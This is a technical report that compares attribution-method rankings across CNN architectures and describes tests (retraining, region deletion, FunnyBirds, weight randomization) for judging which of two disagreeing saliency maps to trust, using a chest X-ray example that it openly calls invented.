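The 18 comparisons cover only ResNet-18, VGG-19 and Inception-v4, the three networks that share three datasets. Each pair of networks is compared on all three datasets, in two deletion orders. Duan and colleagues call a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong. Only the rankings for ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 reached that level, and only on the food images, in both deletion orders. The VGG-19 rankings never correlated strongly with those of either other network, and DenseNet-121 is not in these comparisons.

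Changing the dataset or the deletion order disturbed the ranking about as much as changing the architecture. When only the dataset changed, 5 of 18 correlations were strong. None of the nine correlations between the two deletion orders was strong. Four cases repeated with the ROAD filler again showed no strong correlation, but the cases that differed in network also differed in dataset, so this check is weak evidence about architecture.

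Rankings were much steadier within one training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the order at epoch 200 differed in a single place from the orders at epochs 100 and 150. The learning rate falls towards zero late in this schedule, so those checkpoints probably have similar weights. Their agreement suggests that the measurement adds little noise, but it does not show that a second ResNet-18, trained from another seed, would give the same ranking.

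### What the merged score tells a user with one network

Meta-Rank merges the 26 rankings by counting wins. Let $P$ be the share of cases in which method $p$ ranks above method $q$. The scores $\kappa$ should then satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A method that beats another in 20 of 26 cases should score $\ln(20/6) = 1.20$ higher. Eight methods give 28 such equations, which generally have no exact solution, so the scores fit them only approximately. If one method beats another in every case, the logarithm is infinite, so an implementation needs a correction.

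| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The scores add up to zero, so a positive score means better than the average of these eight methods. Adding a very poor method would raise the other methods' scores without improving their maps. The gap of 0.25 between the top two means the first beats the second in about 56% of cases, or 15 of 26, which is close to a tie. The gap between Input×Gradient and the gradient corresponds to a win rate of about 91%.

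The merged score does not show which networks a method lost on, which is a problem for a user with only one network. Six of the 26 cases use VGG-19, so a method could lose to a rival in all six and still lead that rival by 1.20. Two cases use DenseNet-121, and a method that lost both but won the other 24 would lead by 2.48. The ten ResNet cases influence the result most. The merged score is a reasonable guide to which methods to try first on an unfamiliar network, but someone with a VGG-19 learns more from the six VGG-19 rankings, particularly those on images like their own.

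### One set of networks, four measures

The study by Nourelahi and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. Their ranking of architectures, which led them to recommend ResNet-50, combines four measures that disagree. The accuracies below are those of the normally trained networks. The ranks cover the normal and the adversarially trained version of each architecture, and 1 is best:

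| Architecture | ImageNet accuracy | Pointing game | Localization | Insertion | Deletion | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.14% | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.88% | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.50 |
| AlexNet | 56.55% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.75 |

DenseNet-161 is the most accurate network but ranks fourth in localization and last in deletion. ResNet-50 ranks first on average, although it is second to last in deletion. Deletion scores mostly reflect confidence. Average confidence and average deletion score have a rank correlation of 0.88 across the networks, and lower deletion scores are better, so less confident networks tend to do better. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using insertion or deletion to compare networks whose confidence differs.

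A user choosing a method needs the order of methods within each network, which a network's overall confidence distorts less. The published scores make it possible to compare those orders. The correlations below are a new calculation for the five normally trained networks and the eight methods that run on all of them:

| Measure | ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 | All six pairs without AlexNet | The four pairs with AlexNet |
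|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.48 |
| Localization | 0.98 | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| Insertion | 0.99 | 0.83 to 0.99 | 0.79 to 0.98 |
| Deletion | 0.49 | −0.02 to 0.795 | −0.24 to 0.62 |

By the 0.8 threshold, nine of the ten pairs agree strongly under insertion and none does under deletion, for the same networks, methods and images. Under deletion, some methods even change order. Integrated Gradients beats Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 (0.086 against 0.115, lower is better) but loses on DenseNet-161 (0.132 against 0.119). Each architecture was scored on images it classifies correctly, so these two networks were tested on different images. But the choice of images does not explain the difference between metrics, because on the 2,000 random images the correlation between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 is still 0.95 for localization and 0.44 for deletion.

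Grad-CAM accounts for almost all of AlexNet's low correlations with the other networks in localization. It ranks first on the other four networks and seventh on AlexNet. Without Grad-CAM, AlexNet's correlations rise to between 0.82 and 0.89. AlexNet is the only one of the five with a head of three fully connected layers, like VGG's, where Grad-CAM's averaging discards differences between locations. That may explain its lower rank there, but AlexNet is also far less accurate than the other networks, and Grad-CAM localized well on VGG16 in its original paper. The result is a reason to test Grad-CAM on VGG before relying on a ranking from ResNet or DenseNet.

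Changing how a network is trained can alter the ranking of methods more than changing its architecture, so a ranking from one ResNet-50 may not carry over even to another ResNet-50. On the insertion metric, the ranking on the normal ResNet-50 correlates at 0.99 with the ranking on DenseNet-161, but at −0.67 with the ranking on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. RISE ranks first of eight methods on the normal ResNet-50 and seventh on the adversarially trained one. The ranking also nearly reverses between the two versions of DenseNet-161, with a correlation of −0.69.

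### Averages over many metrics

Klein and colleagues conclude from their LATEC benchmark that rankings typically generalize well across datasets and architectures. For images, the benchmark covers ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and the vision transformer DeiT on ImageNet, satellite photographs and retina scans. Each combination of method, metric, network and dataset has scores for 50 images. The benchmark doesn't include VGG or DenseNet.

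Klein and colleagues name two exceptions. The ranks of Grad-CAM and its relatives differ between architectures in general, while those of LRP differ between convolutional networks and transformers. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, ranks fourth of 14 methods in faithfulness on the convolutional networks and eleventh on the transformer. Klein and colleagues suggest that the Grad-CAM methods' ranks differ because the last layers of different networks may not capture the same kind of content. They attribute the change in LRP's ranks to the different rules it uses on transformers.

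Their tables give separate average ranks for the convolutional networks and the transformer. For faithfulness on images, the two rankings of the 14 shared methods correlate at 0.72, or at 0.84 without LRP and the three CAM methods. These correlations were calculated for this report from the published ranks. A correlation of 0.72 is well above chance for 14 methods, so "generalize well" is a fair description. Duan and colleagues would call the same correlation moderate, so part of the conflict between the two studies is a difference in wording.

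Averaging also makes LATEC's ranks look steadier. Each rank combines 11 faithfulness metrics and three datasets, whereas Meta-Rank's correlations compare single test cases. In the data of Nourelahi and colleagues, averaging each method's ranks over their four measures gives a correlation of 0.93 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, but the correlation under deletion alone is 0.49. Rankings can therefore be much less stable for a user who cares about one measure than LATEC's averages suggest.

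### Stability when the prediction does not change

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, measure how much an attribution map changes when the image changes slightly. They ran Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16. GradientSHAP works like Integrated Gradients but averages over random baselines. They took images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it.

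The comparison includes two maps only if the network's top class is the same for both images, because maps for different classes should differ. The score for each remaining pair is the mean of the maps' structural similarity, the rank correlation of all their values (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and the overlap between their 100 highest values.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
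| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM ranked first in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report an average gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, while the largest spread between networks for any one method was 0.09. They conclude that the choice of method matters more than the choice of network.

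Grad-CAM's lead is too consistent to be chance, but it reflects how smooth its maps are. A 7×7 map changes little when the image shifts slightly, whether or not it marks the right evidence. The rotation test lowers the score of a map that correctly turns with the object, because it compares the same positions before and after rotation. The methods ranked in the same order even on COCO, where the researchers gave each network a new 80-class output layer and did not fine-tune it, so the classes in those maps had no learned meaning.

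The exact figures also need caution. The text gives Grad-CAM scores on ImageNet that range from 0.790 to 0.829 across networks, so they cannot average 0.722. The retention rates, the shares of images whose prediction stayed the same, are also inconsistent. ImageNet's average is given as 63.3%, but the highest rates listed for the five changes average only 41%.

The unchanged-prediction rule is sound for comparing methods on one network, since every method receives the same pairs. It is weaker for comparing networks because, like a confidence threshold, it keeps different images for each network.

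### What could explain the disagreement

| Study | Networks compared | Methods | Measure | Agreement between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | ResNet-18, VGG-19, Inception-v4 | 8 | Accuracy after pixel deletion | Above 0.8 in 2 of 18 comparisons |
| Nourelahi and colleagues | Five convolutional networks | 8 | Four separate measures | Above 0.8 in 20 of 40 comparisons |
| Klein and colleagues | Two convolutional networks, one transformer | 14 | Average of 11 faithfulness metrics | 0.72 |
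| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar | Three convolutional networks, one transformer | 4 | Stability of the map | Same winner in 12 of 12 combinations |
| Hesse and colleagues | VGG-16, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | Up to 19 on the convolutional networks | IDSDS | "Fairly stable" |

With only eight methods, a rank correlation must be at least 0.738 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. A correlation of 0.76 is therefore significant but not strong by Meta-Rank's definition, so although only 2 of 18 pairs correlated strongly, the other 16 were not necessarily unrelated. Moderate correlations are also imprecise. If the eight methods were a random sample of all methods, an observed correlation of 0.7 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.94.

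Near-ties lower the correlation further. Suppose the same four of eight methods rank highest on two networks, but the order within each half is random. The expected correlation is 0.76. Such a pair of networks would usually fail Meta-Rank's threshold, although a user could safely discard the same four methods on both.

In the data of Nourelahi and colleagues, the choice of measure has a large effect on whether a ranking carries over to another architecture. Deletion gave unstable rankings in their study, as it did in Meta-Rank. Missingness bias may contribute, since Meta-Rank does not retrain the networks. On food and ImageNet photographs, ResNet-18 retained less than about a third of its accuracy at every plotted level of deletion, even when the least relevant pixels were removed first, while VGG-19 retained up to about 60%. IDSDS removes one patch of the image at a time and uses a network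 trained for such removals, so this loss of accuracy should not disturb its rankings. The measure does not fully explain the instability, however, because deleting the least relevant pixels first resembles insertion, which was the most stable measure for Nourelahi and colleagues, yet it was as unstable as ordinary deletion in Meta-Rank.

**The set of methods.** Insertion gave a stable ranking in their study largely because the methods fall into two groups. On all five normally trained networks, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP score below Grad-CAM and the four perturbation methods. That split alone would produce an average correlation of 0.71 if the order inside each group were random. Meta-Rank has no comparable split, because all eight of its methods send a signal back to individual pixels. In the benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, 11 of the 19 methods for ordinary convolutional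 networks are versions of Input×Gradient or Integrated Gradients. If smoothing or taking absolute values has a similar effect on every network, much of the ranking will carry over because of these versions.

The ranking of methods can be stable across networks even if a different method comes first on each. If the first and third of 19 methods swap places, the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.99. This matters for IDSDS, where the top method tends to differ between networks with high and low scores.

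The IDSDS results come from ImageNet alone, whereas Meta-Rank also covers satellite images, food and scenes. Restricting Meta-Rank to ImageNet would not bring the two studies into agreement, because none of its six comparisons between networks on that dataset showed a strong correlation. Both of its strong correlations were on food images.

Five of Meta-Rank's eight methods depend on how the software handles ReLUs or on rules for individual layers: DeepLIFT, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM. None of the 19 methods in the IDSDS benchmark needs such rules on a convolutional network. An unmerged normalization layer or a missed ReLU can therefore change ranks in Meta-Rank without affecting the IDSDS ranking. The effect can be large enough to change ranks, since canonization almost closed the gap between Excitation Backprop and LRP on ResNet-50 in tests by Pahde and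 colleagues. LATEC applies LRP's gamma rule to normalization layers as well as convolutions, so its LRP ranks may also depend on whether those layers are merged. The published rankings can't show how much this matters; that would require rerunning Meta-Rank with and without converting the models and comparing the correlations.

No published figure here separates the effect of architecture from that of the random seed. Klein and colleagues have released their maps and scores, which could be used to measure how much averaging over metrics raises the agreement between networks, but they trained at most one network per architecture and dataset. A simple control would be to train several ResNet-18s and several VGG-19s on the same data and rank the eight methods on each network. If the rankings from two ResNet-18s agree no better than those from a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19, the instability in Meta-Rank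 comes from individual training runs, and users would need to test methods on the exact weights they use.

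## When two networks give different maps for the same image

A chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the tube inserted to drain it. A VGG16 and a DenseNet-121 both classify the image correctly. One attribution method, applied at the same layer and resolution and for the same class, marks the edge of the collapsed lung for VGG16 and the tube for DenseNet-121. Either the two networks use different evidence, or the map for at least one of them is wrong.

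This case is invented, but the problem is realistic. A tube means that a doctor has already found the pneumothorax, so a classifier can score well by detecting tubes. Four tests help explain such a disagreement: comparing retrained copies of each network, deleting the disputed regions, trying the method on images whose relevant parts are known, and randomizing the weights. Retraining comes first because the two maps may differ no more than maps from two separately trained copies of VGG16 would.

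### Retrained copies of each architecture

The researcher trains several copies of each architecture and compares their maps within and between architectures. Suppose that each map consists of a pattern typical of its architecture plus independent noise from the training run. Let $r_V$ be the correlation between the maps of two VGG copies and $r_D$ the correlation between those of two DenseNet copies. If both architectures had the same underlying pattern, a VGG map and a DenseNet map would correlate at

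$$r_{VD} = \sqrt{r_V\, r_D}$$

With $r_V = 0.64$ and $r_D = 0.36$, this is 0.48. An observed correlation near 0.48 means changing the architecture alters the maps no more than retraining does. A much lower correlation means the architectures produce maps with different patterns, though either the networks or the method could be the cause.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) made part of this comparison for eight attribution methods. They trained classifiers on two public sets of chest X-rays, with 10,675 images for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. They defined repeatability as the similarity between the maps of two InceptionV3 networks, and reproducibility as the similarity between the maps of an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121. They measured both with the structural similarity index (SSIM),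 which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical maps.

On pneumonia, all eight methods had higher repeatability than reproducibility. On pneumothorax, five did, while SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients showed the reverse. The table gives figures for SmoothGrad and for XRAI, a method that divides the image into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients attributions:

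| Method and dataset | Same X-ray, two InceptionV3s | Same X-ray, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | Different X-rays, one InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.315 |

Arun and colleagues use 0.5 as the minimum acceptable similarity because it is halfway between 0 and 1. The values in the last column, which they calculated from 50 random pairs of maps for their weight-randomization test, are a better minimum. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same patient from two copies of the network have a similarity of 0.643, which is above 0.5. But these maps are barely more alike than XRAI's maps of two different patients, so they show almost no agreement about the individual image.

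The fall from repeatability to reproducibility is weak evidence of an architecture effect. The study included only one DenseNet-121, so it doesn't show how much the maps vary between DenseNet copies. Both InceptionV3s also started from ImageNet weights, which probably makes them more alike than two networks trained from scratch. Differences in classification performance probably don't explain the fall, since the area under the ROC curve on pneumothorax was 0.889 and 0.907 for the two InceptionV3s and 0.909 for DenseNet-121.

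Sigut, Fumero and colleagues trained five copies each of VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and Xception to detect glaucoma in photographs of the optic nerve (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, 2023). They divided each image into the background and six sectors of the optic disc, calculated the share of each saliency map's strongest area that fell in each region, and correlated these shares between networks. Median correlations between copies of the same network were generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. The average correlation between different architectures was about 0.125.

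If the maps from two VGG19s agree this little, a difference between a VGG19 map and a ResNet50 map is weak evidence that architecture affects the maps. The five copies were also trained on partly different images, so they differ in more than the random seed. Sigut and colleagues add that the image may contain redundant evidence, so two networks can perform equally well while using different areas. Low agreement is therefore not necessarily a fault in the explanation method.

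### Why a radiologist's outline cannot settle the question

The map that better matches an expert's outline of the disease is not necessarily more trustworthy. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) measured how well maps matched such outlines on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to provide a human benchmark. The study tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, and four more methods on DenseNet-121 alone.

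Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally matched the outlines best. According to the 2022 preprint, its average overlap with them was still 26.6% worse than the benchmark radiologists', and its map's highest value fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. These results are for ensembles of 30 networks per architecture. A single network's maps overlapped less with the outlines for all ten findings, so someone who runs one DenseNet-121 should expect a poorer match.

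The result for support devices, a category that includes tubes, shows why a poor match is hard to interpret. DenseNet-121 detected these devices with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's highest value fell inside the outline in only 35.7% of cases. The network may have recognized a hospitalized patient from other signs, or Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have missed a thin tube. The outline tests the network and the method together:

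| | Method reports the network accurately | Method misreports the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the diseased area | Map matches the outline | Map usually misses the outline |
| Network uses something else | Map misses the outline | Map misses the outline, or matches it by accident |

Saporta and colleagues point out that three of these combinations lead to a poor match, so we cannot tell from a low score whether the network or the method failed. A good match can be misleading too. Arun and colleagues averaged all the pneumonia boxes from their training and validation images into one fixed map and used it for every patient. This map contains no information about any network, yet it located pneumonia better than seven of the eight attribution methods.

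How well a map matches human outlines also varies with architecture, for reasons that may have little to do with the evidence the network used. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, a study of postmortem CT scans for diagnosing drowning, reports a median overlap with human outlines of 0.48 for AlexNet, 0.34 for VGG16 and 0.14 for InResV2. The InResV2 maps covered the entire outlined area, but only 14% of the mapped area lay inside the outline. A coarse map can produce that result even if the network used the right part of the image.

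Retraining adds further variation. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, the overlap between maps and expert outlines on CheXpert varied substantially between runs that differed only in random initialization. Ranking architectures by this overlap therefore also requires training each one several times.

### Deleting the disputed regions

Deleting parts of the image tests the networks directly. The researcher marks one region that only the VGG16 map highlights and another that only the DenseNet-121 map highlights, then removes each region separately and both together, measuring how much each network's class score drops each time. Removing 100 randomly placed control regions of the same size and shape shows how much each network's score drops by chance.

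Each drop has to be compared with the same network's control regions, not with the other network's drop, because the two networks' class scores may be on different scales. The possible results have different meanings:

| Drops larger than those for the control regions | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Each network responds only to the region in its own map | The networks use different evidence, and both maps are right about it |
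| Both networks respond only to the region in DenseNet's map | The networks share that evidence, and VGG's map is wrong |
| Both networks respond to both regions | The networks share the evidence, and each map omits part of it |
| Neither network responds to one deletion, but both respond to the joint deletion | The regions are redundant, and each map shows only part of the evidence |
| Neither network responds to any deletion | The evidence lies elsewhere, or other areas can replace both regions |

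The choice of filler matters because networks react differently to blank areas. In the X-ray, a black strip in the shape of the tube would still reveal the tube. Filling the tube's area with texture from the surrounding tissue is better, and the control regions should be filled the same way. If another reasonable filler changes the result, the test is inconclusive.

A single image can also be unusual. Repeating the deletions on other X-rays where one network's map marks the lung and the other's marks the tube shows whether the explanation holds for them too.

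### Images whose relevant parts are known

In natural photographs or X-rays, nobody knows in advance which areas a network could use. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) presents a dataset of computer-rendered artificial birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, chosen at random from 2,592 possibilities. The dataset contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

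Because the birds are renderings, the software can remove a beak and draw what lies behind it, which avoids the unnatural patches that make ordinary deletion tests hard to interpret. To make such images familiar to the networks, Hesse and colleagues removed zero to five random parts from each image in half of the training set. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training target gives those species equal probability.

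A researcher cannot tell which parts a network uses just from knowing how the birds were designed. Suppose one species is the only one with both a hooked beak and a red tail, and also the only one with both webbed feet and blue wings. One network could identify it from the beak and tail and another from the feet and wings, and both would always be right. The researcher therefore calculates the same rank correlation as in IDSDS, using the five bird parts instead of the 16 patches.

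Hesse and colleagues rescale this correlation to run from 0 to 1. The table converts their published scores back to ordinary correlations, where 0 means no relationship:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

If Grad-CAM maps for VGG16 and ResNet-50 disagree, these results give more reason to doubt the ResNet-50 map. Input×Gradient is a poor guide to part importance on all three networks. For Integrated Gradients, VGG16 and ResNet-50 differ by 0.16, much more than the change from retraining (0.03 for VGG16 and about 0.04 for ResNet-50). The retraining comparison used only two runs per network, both starting from ImageNet weights, and the study gives no retraining figures for Grad-CAM or RISE.

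Redundancy between parts could also explain the low correlations on ResNet-50. The background objects provide a check that does not depend on the order of the parts. In all three networks, removing a background object lowers the class score by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases, so a map that gives one a large share of the attribution is almost certainly wrong.

A related measure covers every bird part and background object whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. Input×Gradient marked 6% of these unimportant items as important on VGG16 and 46% on ResNet-50. The method also did worse on ResNet-50 in all three tests of whether it found the important parts, so a looser threshold for "important" cannot explain the difference.

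A method can do well on one test and poorly on another, even on the same network. Hesse and colleagues also chose pairs of species that each shared two different parts with the bird in the image, and checked whether the map for each species gave more weight to the parts that species shared. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Integrated Gradients succeeded 98% of the time on ResNet-50 and 92% on VGG16, the opposite order from the table. Grad-CAM succeeded 93% of the time on VGG16, 78% on ResNet-50 and 48% on ViT-B/16.

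The published FunnyBirds results include no DenseNet, so the researcher would have to fine-tune a DenseNet-121 on the birds. The birds are also much simpler than X-rays, and the fine-tuned networks have different weights from the X-ray networks whose maps disagree. If a method fails on the birds, that is a good reason to distrust it on that architecture, but a method that succeeds could still give a wrong X-ray map. The disconnected-region test complements FunnyBirds because it guarantees that certain regions had no influence.

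### Randomizing the weights

An attribution map should change when random numbers replace the network's trained weights, since the new network has learned nothing. In the usual top-down version of this test, the researcher randomizes the last layer first and works back towards the input, comparing the map with the original after each step.

XRAI fails the randomization test. After Arun and colleagues randomized all the weights of an InceptionV3 trained on pneumothorax, its XRAI maps still had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.814 with the originals. The maps of two trained copies had an SSIM of only 0.643. XRAI takes its regions from the image, which probably keeps its maps similar whatever the network has learned. Maps can therefore be highly repeatable because of the image, so the retraining test needs to be paired with the randomization test.

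A large change after randomization is harder to interpret, because noise can produce it too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this from the formula for SSIM. For patches at the same position in maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares their mean values and cannot exceed 1. The second measures how far the two patches vary together:

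$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here $c$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, so with variances of 0.04 and $c = 0.0009$, this factor is about 0.01 and the SSIM is close to 0. A method that produced new random noise for every network would get an almost perfect score.

Binder and colleagues found that two kinds of test ranked explanation methods differently. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP changed less under randomization than maps from the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, which should count against them. But Guided Backpropagation and LRP did better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured the effect on the output. Noise in the gradient maps helps explain the conflict, because it improves the randomization score without making a map more faithful.

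Top-down randomization also preserves information in the layers it has not reached. If the output of those layers does not depend on a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the network's output depend on it. Binder and colleagues kept a VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized everything above. LRP still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish as relevant, and lakes and grass as irrelevant. A faithful method should retain some of this pattern.

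Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose a layer has $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, with the large ones $K$ times the size of the small ones. The weights are random with a mean of zero. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the small group's total exceeds it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

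For $K = 5$ and groups of equal size, this is 6%. If there are nine times as many small activations, it is 17%. So regions that strongly activated the trained layers will usually still dominate the map.

Skip connections preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores before and after were strongly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. They approximate the network as

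$$\hat f(x;\theta) = A(x;\theta) + B(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the randomized weights. Only $A$ depends on them, so a faithful explanation has to keep the part that describes $B$.

Randomizing the last convolution affects VGG, ResNet and DenseNet to different degrees. In VGG, all information passes through that convolution, while in ResNet the skip connection carries the block's input around it. In DenseNet-121, the last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,024 feature maps that reach the classifier, so the other 97% are unchanged. A smaller change in the DenseNet explanation map than in the VGG map is therefore not evidence that the explanation method is worse.

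Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they argue that the randomization test should only detect whether it does, not rank the methods that pass. For two architectures, the fairest version is to randomize every layer and confirm that the class scores no longer resemble the original ones. The researcher can then compare how similar the maps are before and after randomization with how similar the trained network's maps are for different images. Some similarity may remain because bright areas of the image can dominate a random network too.

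Sigut and colleagues ran the full version on their four architectures. The correlation between trained and random networks was at most about 0.25 in absolute value for all nine methods, so they rejected none. They then retrained the networks after changing half of the labels. They dropped Guided Backpropagation and ScoreCAM, which weights feature maps by using them as masks on the image, because both had median correlations near or above 0.5 on ResNet50 and Xception. This rejection may be too strict if the retrained networks also started from ImageNet weights, because they could then share many features with the originals.

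### The chest tube case

The following invented results apply all four tests to the X-ray, with four copies of each network for the retraining test:

| | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between maps of retrained copies | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Drop in class score without the lung edge | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Drop without the tube | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Drop without both | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Drop that only 5 of 100 control regions exceed | 0.6 | 0.8 |
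| Correlation with part deletions on FunnyBirds | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the map of a fully randomized network | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Correlation between maps of different X-rays | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Maps from the two architectures correlate at 0.25. If both architectures had the same pattern, the expected correlation would be $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.60} = 0.67$, so retraining does not explain the disagreement. So far, VGG16 looks more trustworthy because its maps are more repeatable.

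The deletions contradict that impression. Removing the tube strongly affects both networks, while removing the lung edge has no more effect than removing an ordinary control region. Removing both together lowers each network's score by about the sum of the separate drops, so the lung edge is not a hidden substitute for the tube. If two other fillers give the same result, the networks use the same evidence and the VGG16 map is wrong.

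FunnyBirds supports this conclusion and shows that the method's problem with VGG16 is not confined to one X-ray. On a VGG16 fine-tuned on the birds, the method's attributions are almost unrelated to the effects of removing parts of the bird, while on DenseNet-121 they are moderately related.

This may be because the VGG16 map mostly follows the sharp edges in the image, since a VGG16 with random weights produces nearly the same map as the trained one. That would also explain why the retrained copies agreed so well. The DenseNet-121 map changes almost completely when its weights are randomized, which is consistent with the deletion result but does not prove the map is right.

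Both classifiers rely on the tube, so the VGG16 map should be discarded. Comparing the maps with a radiologist's outline would have led to the opposite choice, because the VGG16 map marks the collapsed lung. If a hospital chose VGG16 for that reason, its classifier might miss a pneumothorax in patients who do not yet have a tube.
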